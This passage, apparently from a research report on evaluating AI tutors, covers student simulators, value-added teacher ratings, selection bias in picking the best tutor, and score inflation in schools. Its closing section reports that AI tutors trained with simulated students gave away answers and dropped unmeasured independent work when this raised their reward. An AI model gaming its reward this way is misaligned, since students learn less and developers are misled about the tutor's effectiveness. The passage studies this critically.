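| Same kind of message, such as an answer or a question | 50% | 68% |
| Both right or both wrong | 59% | 58% |
| Same mistake, when the real student made one | 2% | 5% |

Training on real students helped the model imitate how they talk, but not how well they do math. With or without this training, the model was not much better than chance at predicting which problems the real student would get right, and it nearly always made different mistakes. Another trained model matched the student's mistakes most often, but only 8% of the time.

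This test is demanding because a simulator gets no credit for making a different mistake from the real student's, even if it was equally plausible at that point. Matching each student exactly may be unnecessary for training a tutor, if the simulated students make the right range of mistakes. But a tutor that practices mostly on unrealistic mistakes is unlikely to become good at correcting the ones students make.

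Simulated students do better when they only have to seem real. In the PEARL project, Chang and colleagues showed human experts replies at 1,000 points in Eedi conversations and asked whether a student or a simulator had written each one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The experts were right 62% of the time for the project's own simulator, and 63% and 65% for two older ones. This is quite impressive, but a simulator can write a reply that looks like a student's without matching what that particular student would have written.

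Researchers also disagree about what would make simulators more realistic. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a simulator's validity depends on specifying what the learner knows and how that knowledge changes. Adak and colleagues accept that such details constrain the simulation but warn that adding more does not guarantee realism, which only a comparison with real learners can establish.

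Another approach is to build a simulator for each real person. For chess, *StudentSim* first trained a model on the games of 100 players to learn common patterns, then adapted a copy to each of 30 other players. These copies predicted the player's actual move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 when told to imitate that player. The simulators also did better than GPT-5.4 in English writing and math.

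The choice of simulator affected the tutor too. Expert players rated a chess tutor trained with these simulators as more accurate, better at guiding and more personal than one trained with GPT-5.4 as the student. The experts judged the tutor's advice, and nobody measured whether players improved by following it.

The developers also measured how simulators respond to teaching, which matters most if the simulators' gains are to serve as a reward. After a wrong chess move and a tutor's advice, their simulators switched to the recommended move 91% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT-5.4. The developers treat the higher figure as better, but it measures whether the simulator follows advice, not whether the real player would have, and a simulated student who accepts nearly every correction may be too easy to teach. To check this properly, researchers would have to teach the same material in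 two ways to both real and simulated students and see whether the same way works better for both, which none of these comparisons did.

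## Can a gain be credited to the teacher or tutor?

A class can improve a lot in a year without a good teacher. Some students were already improving quickly, some have parents who pay for extra lessons, and a whole class can score well on a test by luck. School systems had to allow for this when they began rating teachers by their students' scores, and researchers have argued for years about how well they succeeded. Developers of AI tutors can solve part, but not all, of this problem by assigning students to tutors at random, which schools rarely do with teachers.

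### How value-added works

Value-added, the measure Jackson used for ninth-grade teachers, compares each student with similar students elsewhere. *Value-Added Modeling* (Koedel, Mihaly and Rockoff, 2015) reviews the methods. In one common version, the analyst first predicts each student's score from the previous year's score and background information such as family income, language and special-education status.

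Suppose only the previous score matters. Koedel and colleagues report that it usually gets a weight of 0.6 to 0.8, so this example uses 0.7. All scores are in SD above or below the average student:

| Student | Last year | Predicted | Actual | Residual (actual − predicted) | Simple gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +1.0 | +0.7 | +0.9 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Ben | −1.0 | −0.7 | −0.6 | +0.1 | +0.4 |

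Ana slipped a little compared with other students, but students who start as high as she did usually slip further, partly because luck raised some of their scores the year before. Her residual is therefore positive. A rating based on simple gains would count her result against her teacher, and would favor teachers whose students started low.

The analyst then averages the residuals of all the teacher's students. If 25 students average +0.20, the class scored a fifth of an SD higher than expected. Some of that is probably luck, so the analyst moves the estimate toward the average for all teachers, which is called shrinkage. The size of the move depends on the estimate's reliability, the share of the variation between class averages that comes from real differences between teachers:

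reliability = teacher variance ÷ (teacher variance + residual variance ÷ number of students)

A variance is the square of a spread. If teachers' true effects have a spread of 0.15 SD and students' residuals have a spread of 0.5 SD, the reliability for 25 students is 0.0225 ÷ (0.0225 + 0.01), or about 0.69. The teacher's estimate becomes 0.69 × 0.20, or 0.14 SD. With more students, the analyst can trust the average more and shrink it less:

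| Students | Reliability | Average residual | Estimate after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.47 | +0.20 | +0.09 |
| 25 | 0.69 | +0.20 | +0.14 |
| 75 | 0.87 | +0.20 | +0.17 |

Shrinkage gives an exceptional teacher with few students an estimate that is too close to average. Koedel and colleagues cite two studies in which shrinkage made ratings only slightly more accurate. If every teacher has the same number of students, it doesn't change their ranking.

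Even with a reliability of 0.69, estimates for individual teachers can be quite wrong. In this example, about one in fifteen exactly average teachers would have a class that scored at least 0.15 SD below expectations through bad luck alone. The true proportion is probably higher, because the formula assumes that each student's luck is independent, whereas a fire alarm during the test can lower the whole class's scores. The only remedy for such shared bad luck is to average over several years.

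The order of the calculation matters too. If the best teachers tend to work in rich schools, predicting scores from family income before estimating teachers' effects will credit some of the teachers' work to their students' wealth. Estimating the effects of income and teachers together avoids this, but it can leave some of the students' advantages in the teachers' ratings.

### The dispute over sorting

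An analyst can adjust only for what is in the records. A principal may assign children with troubled home lives to the most patient teacher, and parents may push for a particular class. If the children in one class would have learned less under any teacher, and nothing in their records shows this, the analyst will attribute their smaller gains to their teacher.

In 2010, the economist Jesse Rothstein tested whether several common value-added models isolate teachers' effects on learning. A fifth-grade teacher can't affect what students learned in fourth grade, but in the models' estimates, fifth-grade teachers appeared to have large effects on their students' fourth-grade progress. Rothstein concluded that the estimates "cannot be interpreted as causal".

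Other researchers replied that a model can fail this test and still be fair. Suppose a school puts the students with the highest fourth-grade scores in Ms. Lee's fifth-grade class. Those students probably gained more than average in fourth grade, so Ms. Lee will seem to have affected their gains before she taught them. But the model that rates her already adjusts for fourth-grade scores, so her rating may be accurate. Koedel and colleagues cite work by Goldhaber and Chaplin showing that Rothstein's test can reject a model that has no bias.

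In *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I* (2014), Raj Chetty, John Friedman and Jonah Rockoff tested whether teacher ratings were biased by studying how scores changed when teachers moved. Suppose a school has three fifth-grade classes of equal size, and a teacher rated +0.30 replaces one rated 0. If the ratings are right, the grade's average score should rise by 0.10 SD. If the new teacher earned the high rating only by getting students who would have done well anyway, the average should stay the same, because the school still has the same children. In data from a large American school district, averages changed by about 97% of the predicted amount.

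Rothstein repeated this analysis in North Carolina and got similar results, but argued in a 2017 comment that the test was invalid. Where higher-rated teachers arrived, students' scores from the year before also tended to be higher, so the students being compared already differed. After adjusting for this, Rothstein estimated the bias at perhaps 10–35% of the variance of teachers' true effects. If those effects have a spread of 0.15 SD, the bias has a spread of about 0.05 to 0.09 SD. That is slightly less than the chance variation for a class of 25, but it doesn't average out as the teacher has more students.

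Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff responded that students' earlier scores are a poor check because they are not independent of the teachers' ratings. A teacher who moves from fourth grade to fifth may have taught the same students the year before, in which case one good year raises both the teacher's rating and the students' earlier scores. They argued that the bias was small once they allowed for such overlaps.

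Koedel and colleagues also point to experiments by Thomas Kane, Douglas Staiger and others that assigned students to teachers at random. Teachers' earlier value-added predicted the results fairly well, which is probably the best evidence that the ratings mostly reflect teaching. But schools swapped classes only among their own teachers, so these experiments can't show whether the ratings are fair to teachers in different schools. Researchers still disagree about how large the bias is, which matters much more to a teacher facing dismissal than to a researcher studying thousands of teachers. Rockoff, who co-wrote the review, is also a party to the dispute.

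### Small shares and large effects

In 2014 the American Statistical Association warned that value-added models usually measure correlation rather than causation, and that ranking teachers by the results could make schools worse. It also asked for a measure of precision with every estimate. According to its statement, most studies attribute 1% to 14% of the variation in test scores to teachers.

That range is compatible with large effects. In the example above, teachers account for 0.15 × 0.15, or 2.25%, of the variation among students. Yet replacing a teacher one SD below average with one who is one SD above would raise a class's scores by 0.30 SD, which is large by Kraft's benchmarks. The teachers' share is small because students differ so much for other reasons. An AI tutor could likewise explain a tiny share of the differences between students and still be well worth having.

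### What happened when schools used the ratings

Between 2009 and 2017, most American states introduced tougher teacher evaluations, usually combining students' test results with classroom observations. Joshua Bleiberg, Eric Brunner and colleagues, in *Taking Teacher Evaluation to Scale* (2021), compared states that made the change at different times. They found no average effect on achievement, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out a gain as small as 0.015 standard deviations. More rigorously designed systems did not clearly do better.

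The Gates Foundation's Intensive Partnerships program, which cost about $575 million, also had disappointing results. It helped three school districts and four charter school networks build teacher evaluation systems and use them in decisions about hiring, training, pay and dismissal. *Improving Teaching Effectiveness* (2018), a report by the research organization RAND, found that students' results were not dramatically better than at similar schools outside the program. The districts and networks rated very few of their teachers as poor.

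Washington, D.C., had more success with a stricter system called IMPACT, which dismissed teachers who were rated low two years in a row and paid large bonuses to the best. Thomas Dee and James Wyckoff, in *Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance* (2015), compared teachers just below a cutoff with those just above it, who were otherwise very similar. Teachers just below the dismissal cutoff were 11 percentage points more likely to leave voluntarily. Those who stayed improved their ratings by 0.27 of the standard deviation among teachers.

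This improvement was in the same rating that decided who kept their job, so Campbell's law is an obvious worry. Melinda Adnot, Dee and colleagues later studied students' scores instead. When low-rated teachers left and the city replaced them, scores rose by 0.14 SD in reading and 0.21 SD in math.

These studies are an imperfect test of value-added, because the systems combined it with observations and most of them changed little about who taught. They do show that a rating is of limited use to a school that can't or won't act on it. A developer of AI tutors can act on a rating far more easily, by replacing a weak version for every student overnight, which makes it more important to know whether the new version is better.

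### What random assignment leaves unsolved

If a coin flip decides which students get a tutor, the preferences of parents and principals don't affect the assignment. With enough students, the two groups will be alike even in ways that nobody recorded, so developers don't have to take a side in the dispute over sorting. But sorting can return after the coin flip, when students drop out or choose how much to use the tutor.

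The adaptive and fixed groups in the Taipei trial lost almost equal shares of their students, which is reassuring. In the GRE study, Northcutt and colleagues discarded 186 sessions, about 8% of those that had passed the earlier checks, because the students had barely worked with their AI tutor. To stay in, a student had to send at least three messages, attempt three different practice problems and submit five practice answers.

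The rule for discarding students did not depend on their final scores, but students who give up on a tutor may be the ones it fails to teach. If the discarded students had gained no more than the video watchers, the AI tutors' advantage over the videos would have been about 5.7 percentage points instead of 6.15, which hardly changes the conclusion. Such a rule could favor a tutor much more if half its students gave up, so a developer comparing tutors should count everyone assigned to each.

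When few students use the tutor, a trial that counts everyone can show that offering it achieved little, but not what using it for an hour a week would do. *Even With Human Help, Kids Need Motivation to Use AI Tutors*, from NSSA, a tutoring research group at Stanford, describes a trial that scheduled two 30-minute sessions a week. Almost half the children who were supposed to work alone never used the tutor, and those who did averaged two to five minutes a week. Human support added one minute a week in one district and 4.4 in the other.

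Researchers can estimate the effect on students who used the tutor with a simple correction:

effect on users = effect of offering the tutor ÷ share of students who used it

If offering a tutor raises average scores by 0.03 SD and half the students accept, the effect on users is 0.06 SD. This assumes that the offer doesn't affect students who decline it. That was doubtful in the University of Maryland trial, where grades were lower even among students who never opened the assistant. Comparing users directly with non-users would be worse, because students who choose to use a tutor may be more motivated, and the researcher could again adjust only for what the records contain.

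The comparison group also determines what a gain means. Two summaries of the Khanmigo trial in Tennessee, for example, focus on different comparisons. Khan Academy emphasizes the gain over a comparison group that also used educational software. *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either* (Barshay, 2026) emphasizes that access to Khanmigo did not improve results beyond those of Khan Academy practice alone.

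These summaries are compatible, because the first is about the whole package and the second only about the AI tutor. A developer can make a tutor look more effective simply by choosing an easier comparison:

| Comparison group | What a higher score with the tutor would show |
|---|---|
| Unrelated videos | The tutor and its exercises together teach something |
| The same exercises without the tutor | The tutor adds something to practice |
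| The school's usual lessons | The school would gain by switching |
| A human tutor | The AI tutor could replace a person without loss |

Northcutt and colleagues had no group that practiced GRE problems alone, so the six-point advantage over the video watchers includes whatever students would have learned from an hour of exercises.

### AI and human math tutors

*AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* (Cambridge University Press & Assessment, December 1, 2026) describes a study of math teaching that found AI fast and largely accurate, but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* (2026), in the British teachers' magazine Tes, adds that one AI tool struggled to give students good feedback. The researchers called the evidence for AI tutors "lacking", but the British government plans to provide the tutors to disadvantaged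 students.

A human tutor is a demanding comparison, so an AI tutor can do worse than one and still be useful. Suppose a human tutor raises scores by 0.30 SD and an AI tutor by 0.15 SD. A school that already employs the human tutor should not switch, but one that can't afford a human tutor should compare the AI tutor with the worksheets or software its students would otherwise use. For that school, 0.15 SD might be excellent value.

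Megan Ennion, a doctoral researcher at the University of Cambridge, ran a trial with both kinds of comparison, described in *How can we … examine the impact of interactions with LLM chatbot tutors* (Ennion, 2025). Ennion randomly assigned about 150 students at an English sixth-form college to a human teacher, a simplified version of Khanmigo, or the open internet. The students were given up to eight math questions that were meant to be too hard for them, and they could stop whenever they liked.

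东方财富网's *研究：AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a study in which students worked in two 20-minute rounds. Both the teacher and the AI tutor gave hints instead of answers. Students with the teacher solved the most problems. Students with the AI tutor reported more effort in the second round than those with the teacher. The groups did not differ significantly in their willingness to take on hard problems afterward.

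| Help available | Students who felt stressed afterward |
|---|---|
| Human teacher | 5.8% |
| AI tutor | 19.2% |
| Web search with AI features off | 32% |

The AI tutor seems to make math more stressful than a teacher does, but less stressful than a search engine does. These percentages come from only 154 questionnaires and correspond to about 3 of 52 students with the teacher, 10 of 52 with the AI tutor and 16 of 50 with the search engine, so the gap between the teacher and the AI tutor is only about seven students.

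The trial also did not measure a learning gain, because students had help while they solved the problems. Ennion set out to study effort and persistence, which this design suits better.

The result may also depend on which human teacher the AI tutor was compared with. Ennion describes the students' help as coming from "a human teacher". If one person taught the whole group, the result may reflect that person's talent as much as the advantages of human tutoring. Value-added research suggests that teachers differ enough for this to matter.

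Northcutt and colleagues had more human tutors, but still only nine for each section of the GRE, who each taught between one and 21 students. Students of AI tutors gained 0.58 percentage points less than students of human tutors, with a 90% interval from −2.18 to +1.03. The researchers had decided to call the two groups' gains equivalent if the whole interval lay within about four points of zero, and it did. They could not establish equivalence for the verbal section alone.

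The interval is surprisingly narrow. Its margin is 1.6 points either way, but a simple calculation from 140 human-tutored sessions, with gains that vary by about 16 points, gives roughly 2.3. When students share a tutor, the result is normally less certain, because one unusually good tutor affects all of them. The statistical correction for this is unreliable with so few tutors. The wider margin would still fit within the four-point limit, so the broad conclusion probably holds for these tutors, but it is less certain to hold for nine others.

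### Why the winner looks better than it is

In five of the seven GRE topics, the best AI tutor produced a larger average gain than the human tutors did. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it compares the best of 13 AI results with the human average. A different AI tutor had the largest gain in each topic, and each topic covered only some of the 27 questions. Some tutors may be better at certain topics, but chance would also produce a different winner each time.

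Suppose a developer tests several tutors that are all equally good. Each one's measured gain will be a little above or below the true gain, and the developer will pick whichever had the most luck. The expected exaggeration grows with the number of tutors. This table assumes about 163 sessions per tutor, the average in the GRE study, which gives each result a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points:

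| Equally good tutors compared | Expected overstatement of the winner's gain |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 points |
| 5 | 1.5 points |
| 12 | 2.1 points |
| 40 | 2.8 points |

The best and worst of the twelve tutors in the GRE study differed by about four points. If all twelve had been equally good, luck alone would have produced a gap of about 4.2 points on average. The tutors may still differ in quality, but a school that picked the top one on this evidence could easily have picked an average tutor. Tutors also joined the study as companies released them, so some of the differences may come from the kinds of students who signed up later in the summer.

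Shrinkage helps here as it does with teachers. If the tutors' true gains have a spread of 1 point, the reliability of each result is about 0.38, and a tutor that scored 2 points above average is probably only about 0.8 points better than average. A developer would need around 600 sessions per tutor to reach the reliability of 0.69 in the teacher example. If the true spread is smaller, the developer needs more sessions, but choosing the wrong tutor does less harm.

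*Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, distinguishes overstating the winner's gain from choosing the wrong winner. Suppose tutor A truly raises scores by 10 points and tutor B by 12, but trials measure gains of 15 for A and 13 for B. A developer who picks A overstates its gain by 5 points, while students lose only the 2 extra points B would have given them. If the developer has to choose one and the trials were equally large, the tutor with the highest measured gain is still the best bet. The 5-point exaggeration matters more when a school is deciding whether the tutor is worth its price.

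The same luck can make a small advantage over humans look well established. The GRE study's most striking claim is that Gemma 4 31B, a small model from Google, matched human tutors at 918 times lower cost per point gained. The equivalence test had a p-value of .044, just under the usual limit of .05, and the researchers ran such tests on a dozen tutors without correcting for the number of tests. A standard correction would make this result non-significant. At about 7 cents a session, the tutor is cheap enough that many schools might reasonably accept some loss in learning, but they should not assume that it matches human tutors.

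Exaggeration can also build up over a series of experiments. *MUSE* (2025), a paper on designing experiments with many options, cites research showing that adding up only the statistically significant effects inflates the total. A company that tests 40 changes to its tutor, keeps the ones that seem to work and adds up their measured gains will probably overstate how much students benefit.

Statisticians can correct for this. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) presents a method for estimating the winner's true performance that adjusts for how much selection has distorted the measured result. The result for a tutor far ahead of its rivals needs little correction, since luck alone is unlikely to explain the lead, while the result for one that barely beat ten others needs more. A simpler remedy is to test the winner again on new students. The luck that helped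 it win won't systematically help it in the second trial, so a developer who reports only the second result avoids the exaggeration, but has to recruit another few hundred students.

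## Do test scores keep their meaning when they become the target?

Testing a winning tutor again on new students corrects for luck. But if the tutor makes students better at the test without making them much better at the subject, the second trial will show the same misleading gain. Researchers call this score inflation, a rise in scores on one test that overstates how much students have learned. Most of the evidence comes from schools, where teachers have for decades been under pressure to raise scores.

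### A small sample of a large subject

In Education Week (2008), the testing expert Daniel Koretz compares a test to an opinion poll. A pollster asks perhaps a thousand people how they will vote because nobody can ask millions. Similarly, a math test uses about 40 questions to estimate what a student learned in a year. If a campaign found out which thousand people the pollster would call and took them to dinner, its poll numbers would rise, but the election result would hardly change.

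Scores become inflated in this way only if teachers neglect material that matters but is not on the test, and can predict something about the next test, such as its content, format or scoring. Teachers usually can predict this, because test makers keep each year's version similar to the last to make the scores comparable.

Koretz (2005), in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores*, argues that teaching to the test can do harm even when the test matches the curriculum, contrary to a common defense of the practice. Even if every question is worth asking, the test leaves out other worthwhile material, and scores become inflated if teachers drop that material.

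### Which responses inflate scores

*Toward a framework for validating gains under high-stakes conditions* (Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton, 2001) classifies the ways teachers prepare students by how each affects the meaning of a gain. Spending more time teaching, working harder and teaching more effectively all produce real gains. Teachers can also reallocate time from untested to tested material, coach students on the details of a particular test, or cheat.

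Suppose a test covers the same half of a course every year, and a student can answer 60% of questions on either half. This table shows how different responses might change the student's score and knowledge:

| Response | Knows of tested half | Knows of untested half | Test score | Knows of whole course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Better teaching | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
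| Reallocation | 80% | 50% | 80% | 65% |
| Coaching on format | 60% | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| Cheating | 60% | 60% | 95% | 60% |

Reallocation raises the score more than better teaching does, but it produces only half as much learning. The student knows more than before, but 15 of the 20 extra points are inflation. Reallocation would not have inflated the score if the teacher had taken the time from something unimportant.

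A little coaching can be harmless. A student who has never seen a multiple-choice answer sheet may score too low, and ten minutes of practice makes the score more accurate. But a teacher can also show students how to answer "3x + 5 = 20" by trying each of the four options, a method that doesn't work when an equation comes without options. Cheating, such as giving students the answers or changing their answers afterward, raises scores without teaching anything.

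### The district that changed tests

The first direct evidence came from a large, poor urban school district in the United States. In 1987 the district replaced the commercial multiple-choice test it had used to judge its schools with a similar one from another series. For *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (1991), Koretz, Linn and colleagues gave the old test to 840 third graders in randomly chosen classrooms in 1990. Teachers no longer had any reason to prepare students for it, so it could serve as an audit test, a separate test of the same subject with no stakes attached.

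The district reported its results in grade equivalents. A score of 3.7 is average for American students in the seventh month of third grade, when the district gave its tests. These are the math results for the typical school:

| Year and test | Grade equivalent |
|---|---|
| 1986, old test, last year of use | 4.25 |
| 1987, new test, first year of use | 3.7 |
| 1990, new test, fourth year of use | 4.3 |
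| 1990, old test, given by the researchers | 3.8 |

The published scores dropped in 1987 and then fully recovered. But on the old test, students in 1990 were about four months behind those of 1986. The two tests compared students with national samples from different years, and correcting for this lowers the 1990 students' score on the old test to 3.7. The new test therefore made third graders look about six months more advanced than the old one did.

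About 750 students took both tests in 1990, which gives a cleaner comparison. The typical student was at the 67th percentile in math on the district's test and at the 51st on the old one. The gap was smaller in vocabulary (48th and 35th) and smallest in reading (42nd and 38th). The researchers also wrote their own test, which covered the same content but included open-ended questions. They used two other districts to adjust for its difficulty. Students scored 15 percentile points lower on it in math and 7 lower in reading.

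Students might have tried less hard on tests that didn't count. To check, the researchers gave another group a no-stakes version of the district's current test, with new questions of the same kind. These students' scores were within two percentile points of their official ones. Practice from the first test could have hidden some loss of effort, but probably not enough to explain a 16-point gap.

This check also shows that new questions are not enough to prevent score inflation. Students did just as well on new questions written to the same pattern, and their scores fell only on a test built differently. A developer who checks a tutor with new questions from the same template could miss inflation completely.

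Koretz and colleagues studied one grade in one district, which they had promised not to name. In *Source of Lake Wobegon*, Richard Phelps complains that much of the case for score inflation rests on this unidentified district and its unidentified tests. He blames inflated scores on lax test security rather than high stakes. Poor security may well explain some inflation elsewhere, but it is a less convincing explanation here, because students who had seen leaked questions should have done worse when the questions changed.

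### Kentucky and Texas

Later researchers could study whole states by using the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) as the audit test. The federal government gives NAEP to a sample of students in each state, and nobody's job depends on the results. Each student answers only some of the questions, so the test can cover far more of a subject than one student could in a single sitting.

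In the early 1990s, Kentucky introduced a demanding new test that required written answers, and rewarded or penalized schools according to their results. Scores rose quickly. To find out how much of the rise was real, Koretz and Sheila Barron compared it with Kentucky's results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) in RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (1998). Fourth graders' reading scores rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation (SD) in two years on the state test but did not rise on NAEP. Between 1992 and 1996, math scores rose by 0.61 SD in fourth grade and 0.52 SD in eighth grade on the state test, compared with 0.17 and 0.13 SD on NAEP.

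Kentucky's teachers also attributed the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to better knowledge or skills, according to a survey reported in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996). The state's education commissioner, however, took "strong exception" when an expert panel that included Koretz concluded that the gains were exaggerated (Education Week, 1995).

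Some real improvement may have come later. Hoff (1999), in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*, reports that Kentucky's fourth graders scored higher in reading on NAEP in 1998 than in 1994, and that the gain remained statistically significant after a researcher accounted for the students with disabilities whom schools had left out of the 1998 test.

The stakes were even higher in Texas, where students had to pass the state test to graduate and the results affected some educators' pay. Journalists and politicians called the rise in scores the "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared this rise with Texas students' NAEP scores. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth graders' reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 SD on the state test, depending on the racial or ethnic group, and by 0.13 to 0.15 SD on NAEP, which was close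 to the national trend.

The gap between Black and white students also shrank considerably on the state test while growing slightly on NAEP. By 1998, it was about half as large on the state test as on NAEP. Klein and colleagues suggest that schools with many poor and minority students may have spent more time on test preparation. Some of the narrowing may also have occurred because the state test was easy, so students who already got nearly everything right had little room to improve.

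The researchers had decided to compare the state test with NAEP because of odd results from 20 Texas schools. In spring 1997, a few weeks after about 2,000 fifth graders there had taken the state test, the researchers gave them three other tests. Schools that did well on one of these three usually did well on the others. For example, the correlation between school averages in math and in multiple-choice science was 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. But the correlation between school averages on the state math test and on the researchers' math test was 0.02. For individual students it was 0.46, so the state test did measure some math, but its school averages didn't show which of these schools were better at it. The researchers had not chosen the 20 schools to represent Texas and were reluctant to draw conclusions from them.

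Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* objects that students should improve more on a test matched to their state's curriculum than on a general one. This is a fair point, because if Texas taught fractions in fourth grade and NAEP tested something else, students could have learned a lot that NAEP missed. It is a less plausible explanation for most of the difference in reading, where the curriculum varies less from state to state. It also can't explain why the state's math test and another math test ranked the 20 schools so differently. But NAEP is imperfect too, and when two tests cover different material, the gap between them is an upper estimate of inflation.

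### Chicago and Kenya

In 1996, Chicago began putting schools with low test scores on probation and making students in some grades repeat the year if they scored too low. In *High Stakes in Chicago*, published in Education Next, the economist Brian Jacob examines whether the gains that followed were real. In the full study, published in 2005, he found that scores on the city's test rose sharply compared with earlier trends and with other Midwestern cities. On a state test with lower stakes, younger students did not improve as a result of the policy. An analysis of individual questions suggested that the gains on the city's test came from test-specific skills and greater effort.

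Teachers also spent less time on science and social studies, and they placed more students in special education, where scores often didn't count. Leaving out those scores can raise the average without anyone learning more.

Some Chicago teachers cheated outright. Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for classes whose scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and whose answer sheets showed suspicious patterns, such as the same run of answers from many students. They estimated that a teacher or administrator had tampered with results in at least 4–5% of elementary classrooms each year. When the district later retested more than a hundred classes under close supervision, scores in the suspected classes fell by more than a grade level on average. Classes with large gains but ordinary answer sheets kept their gains, which cleared their teachers of suspicion.

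These American studies compare scores over time or between places, so something other than the stakes could have caused part of the difference. Paul Glewwe, Nauman Ilias and Michael Kremer avoided this problem by studying an experiment in rural Kenya, in which half of 100 primary schools were randomly chosen for a two-year bonus program. Teachers in schools with the best or most improved exam results won prizes worth roughly 20–40% of a month's salary. Students who missed the exam were given very low scores, so teachers couldn't gain by keeping weak students at home.

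In the second year, students in the bonus schools scored about 0.14 SD higher on the government exams used to award the prizes, but no higher on a separate exam with no prizes attached. Teachers held more exam preparation sessions, but they did not attend school more often or assign more homework. Students' advantage on the government exams disappeared after the program ended. Because assignment was random, this is some of the best evidence that rewarding scores can inflate them.

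Bonuses do not always have this result. In a larger experiment in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman (2011) found that bonuses for math and language scores raised students' results on conceptual questions as well as routine ones. Scores also rose in science and social studies, which carried no bonus. The prizes and exams differed in many ways from those in Kenya, so it is unclear why the results differed.

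### Students near the pass mark

Schools often have to raise their pass rate rather than their average score. If the pass mark is 60, a student who goes from 58 to 61 improves the school's result, but one who goes from 20 to 40 does not, so teachers have a reason to focus on students just below the mark. Testing specialists call this triage, and the handbook *Educational Measurement* (2026) lists it with score inflation and cheating as an unintended consequence of accountability.

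Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach (2010) studied test scores in Chicago after the reforms of 1996 and the 2002 introduction of No Child Left Behind, a federal law that penalized schools if too few students passed. They compared students tested under the new rules with earlier students who had similar starting scores but took the tests when less depended on the results. Scores rose noticeably for students in the middle of the range, but the weakest students gained little or nothing. Which students gained varied with the pass mark, which suggests that teachers were responding to the mark itself.

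Triage differs from score inflation because the students in the middle may have learned a great deal. The pass rate is misleading because it doesn't show that others were left behind. A developer who optimizes a tutor on the share of students who reach "mastery" would create the same incentive. Using the average gain avoids the problem of a fixed pass mark, but it still rewards a focus on the students who are easiest to improve.

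### Real gains alongside inflation

The best evidence that accountability can also produce real learning comes from the same federal law. Some states already held schools accountable for test scores, so the law changed less there. Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob (2011) compared how NAEP scores changed in those states and in the others. By 2007, the law had raised fourth graders' math scores by a little over 0.2 SD. It also seemed to help eighth graders in math, especially low-scoring students, but it had no detectable effect on fourth graders' reading.

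This conclusion depends on the assumption that the two groups of states would have followed similar paths without the law, which nobody can check directly. But schools were not under pressure to raise NAEP scores, so coaching for state tests is an unlikely explanation for the gain. The gain of 0.2 SD is also large by Kraft's benchmarks, which makes it evidence against the view that test pressure only inflates scores.

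Dee and Jacob's finding is compatible with those from Texas and Kentucky. In the reallocation example, the student's score rose by 20 points and their knowledge by 5. A researcher would find a real improvement on an audit test and would find inflation by comparing the two tests. Fourth-grade math scores in Texas followed this pattern. NAEP scores rose by 0.25 to 0.43 SD between 1992 and 1996, well above the national trend, while scores on the state test rose much more.

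Inflation also seems to be smaller on average than in the best-known cases. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compared two-year changes on state tests with those on NAEP from 2009 to 2024, leaving out periods when a state changed its test or pass marks. State scores improved by about 0.05 SD more than NAEP scores every two years, compared with about 0.08 SD in earlier studies. Some of the 0.05 SD gap may come from differences in what the tests cover, so inflation could account for less than the full gap.

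A difference of 0.05 SD would add up to 0.10 SD over four years, which equals the median effect in the trials behind Kraft's benchmarks. A developer could easily mistake inflation of that size for evidence that a product works. Still, the estimated correlation between true changes on state tests and on NAEP is between 0.74 and 0.83. States that improved more on their own tests usually improved more on NAEP too, so state scores remained a useful guide to progress, even though they overstated it.

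### How an AI tutor could inflate a score

An AI tutor could respond to a test in most of the ways that teachers do, but there is much less evidence that tutors have done so with real students:

| Response | What a tutor might do | Evidence from AI tutors |
|---|---|---|
| Better teaching | Choose problems of suitable difficulty | Real students in Taipei scored higher on an unassisted exam |
| Reallocation | Skip topics that the test rarely covers | With simulated students, a tutor stopped setting independent work, which its reward did not measure |
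| Coaching | Teach tricks for the test's format | Inferred from schools |
| Cheating | Give students the answers | Tutors handed answers to simulated students when this raised the reward |
| Triage | Concentrate on students near the pass mark | Inferred from schools |

How a tutor inflates scores depends partly on what it knows about the test. The greatest risk is access to the item bank, the stock of questions each test is drawn from. If the bank has 300 questions and each test uses 30, a tutor could rehearse all 300 with its students over a term. Every test would look new, but the students would have already seen every question. This would be close to cheating even if the tutor never revealed which questions were coming.

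A tutor that knows only a test's format can still coach students for it. It might teach them to answer a multiple-choice equation question by trying each option, or to write the phrases that earn marks in a short essay. Past papers also show which topics come up. If ten years of geometry papers ask only about triangles whose height is drawn inside them, a tutor can save time by never mentioning other triangles.

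Keeping past papers out of a tutor's instructions may not be enough. Language models learn from large amounts of text, much of it from the internet, and that text may include published exams. Texas released its questions after each test, and the next year's were very similar, so a model that had read the old papers could have roughly predicted the new questions.

Reinforcement learning could produce coaching even if the tutor had never seen the test. If teaching students to try each option raised the reward even slightly, training would make the tutor do it more often. Northcutt and colleagues hid the final test from their tutors, which works well for a single trial but less well if a developer trains a tutor over thousands of rounds on tests of the same kind, because the scores gradually reveal what the tests reward.

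Teachers and AI tutors also come under pressure in different ways. Koretz told Tes that teachers can start teaching to a test without formal rewards or penalties, as long as they think scores are what will matter for them. A language model has no career to protect, but only its developer's training can make it hold back as if it had a professional conscience.

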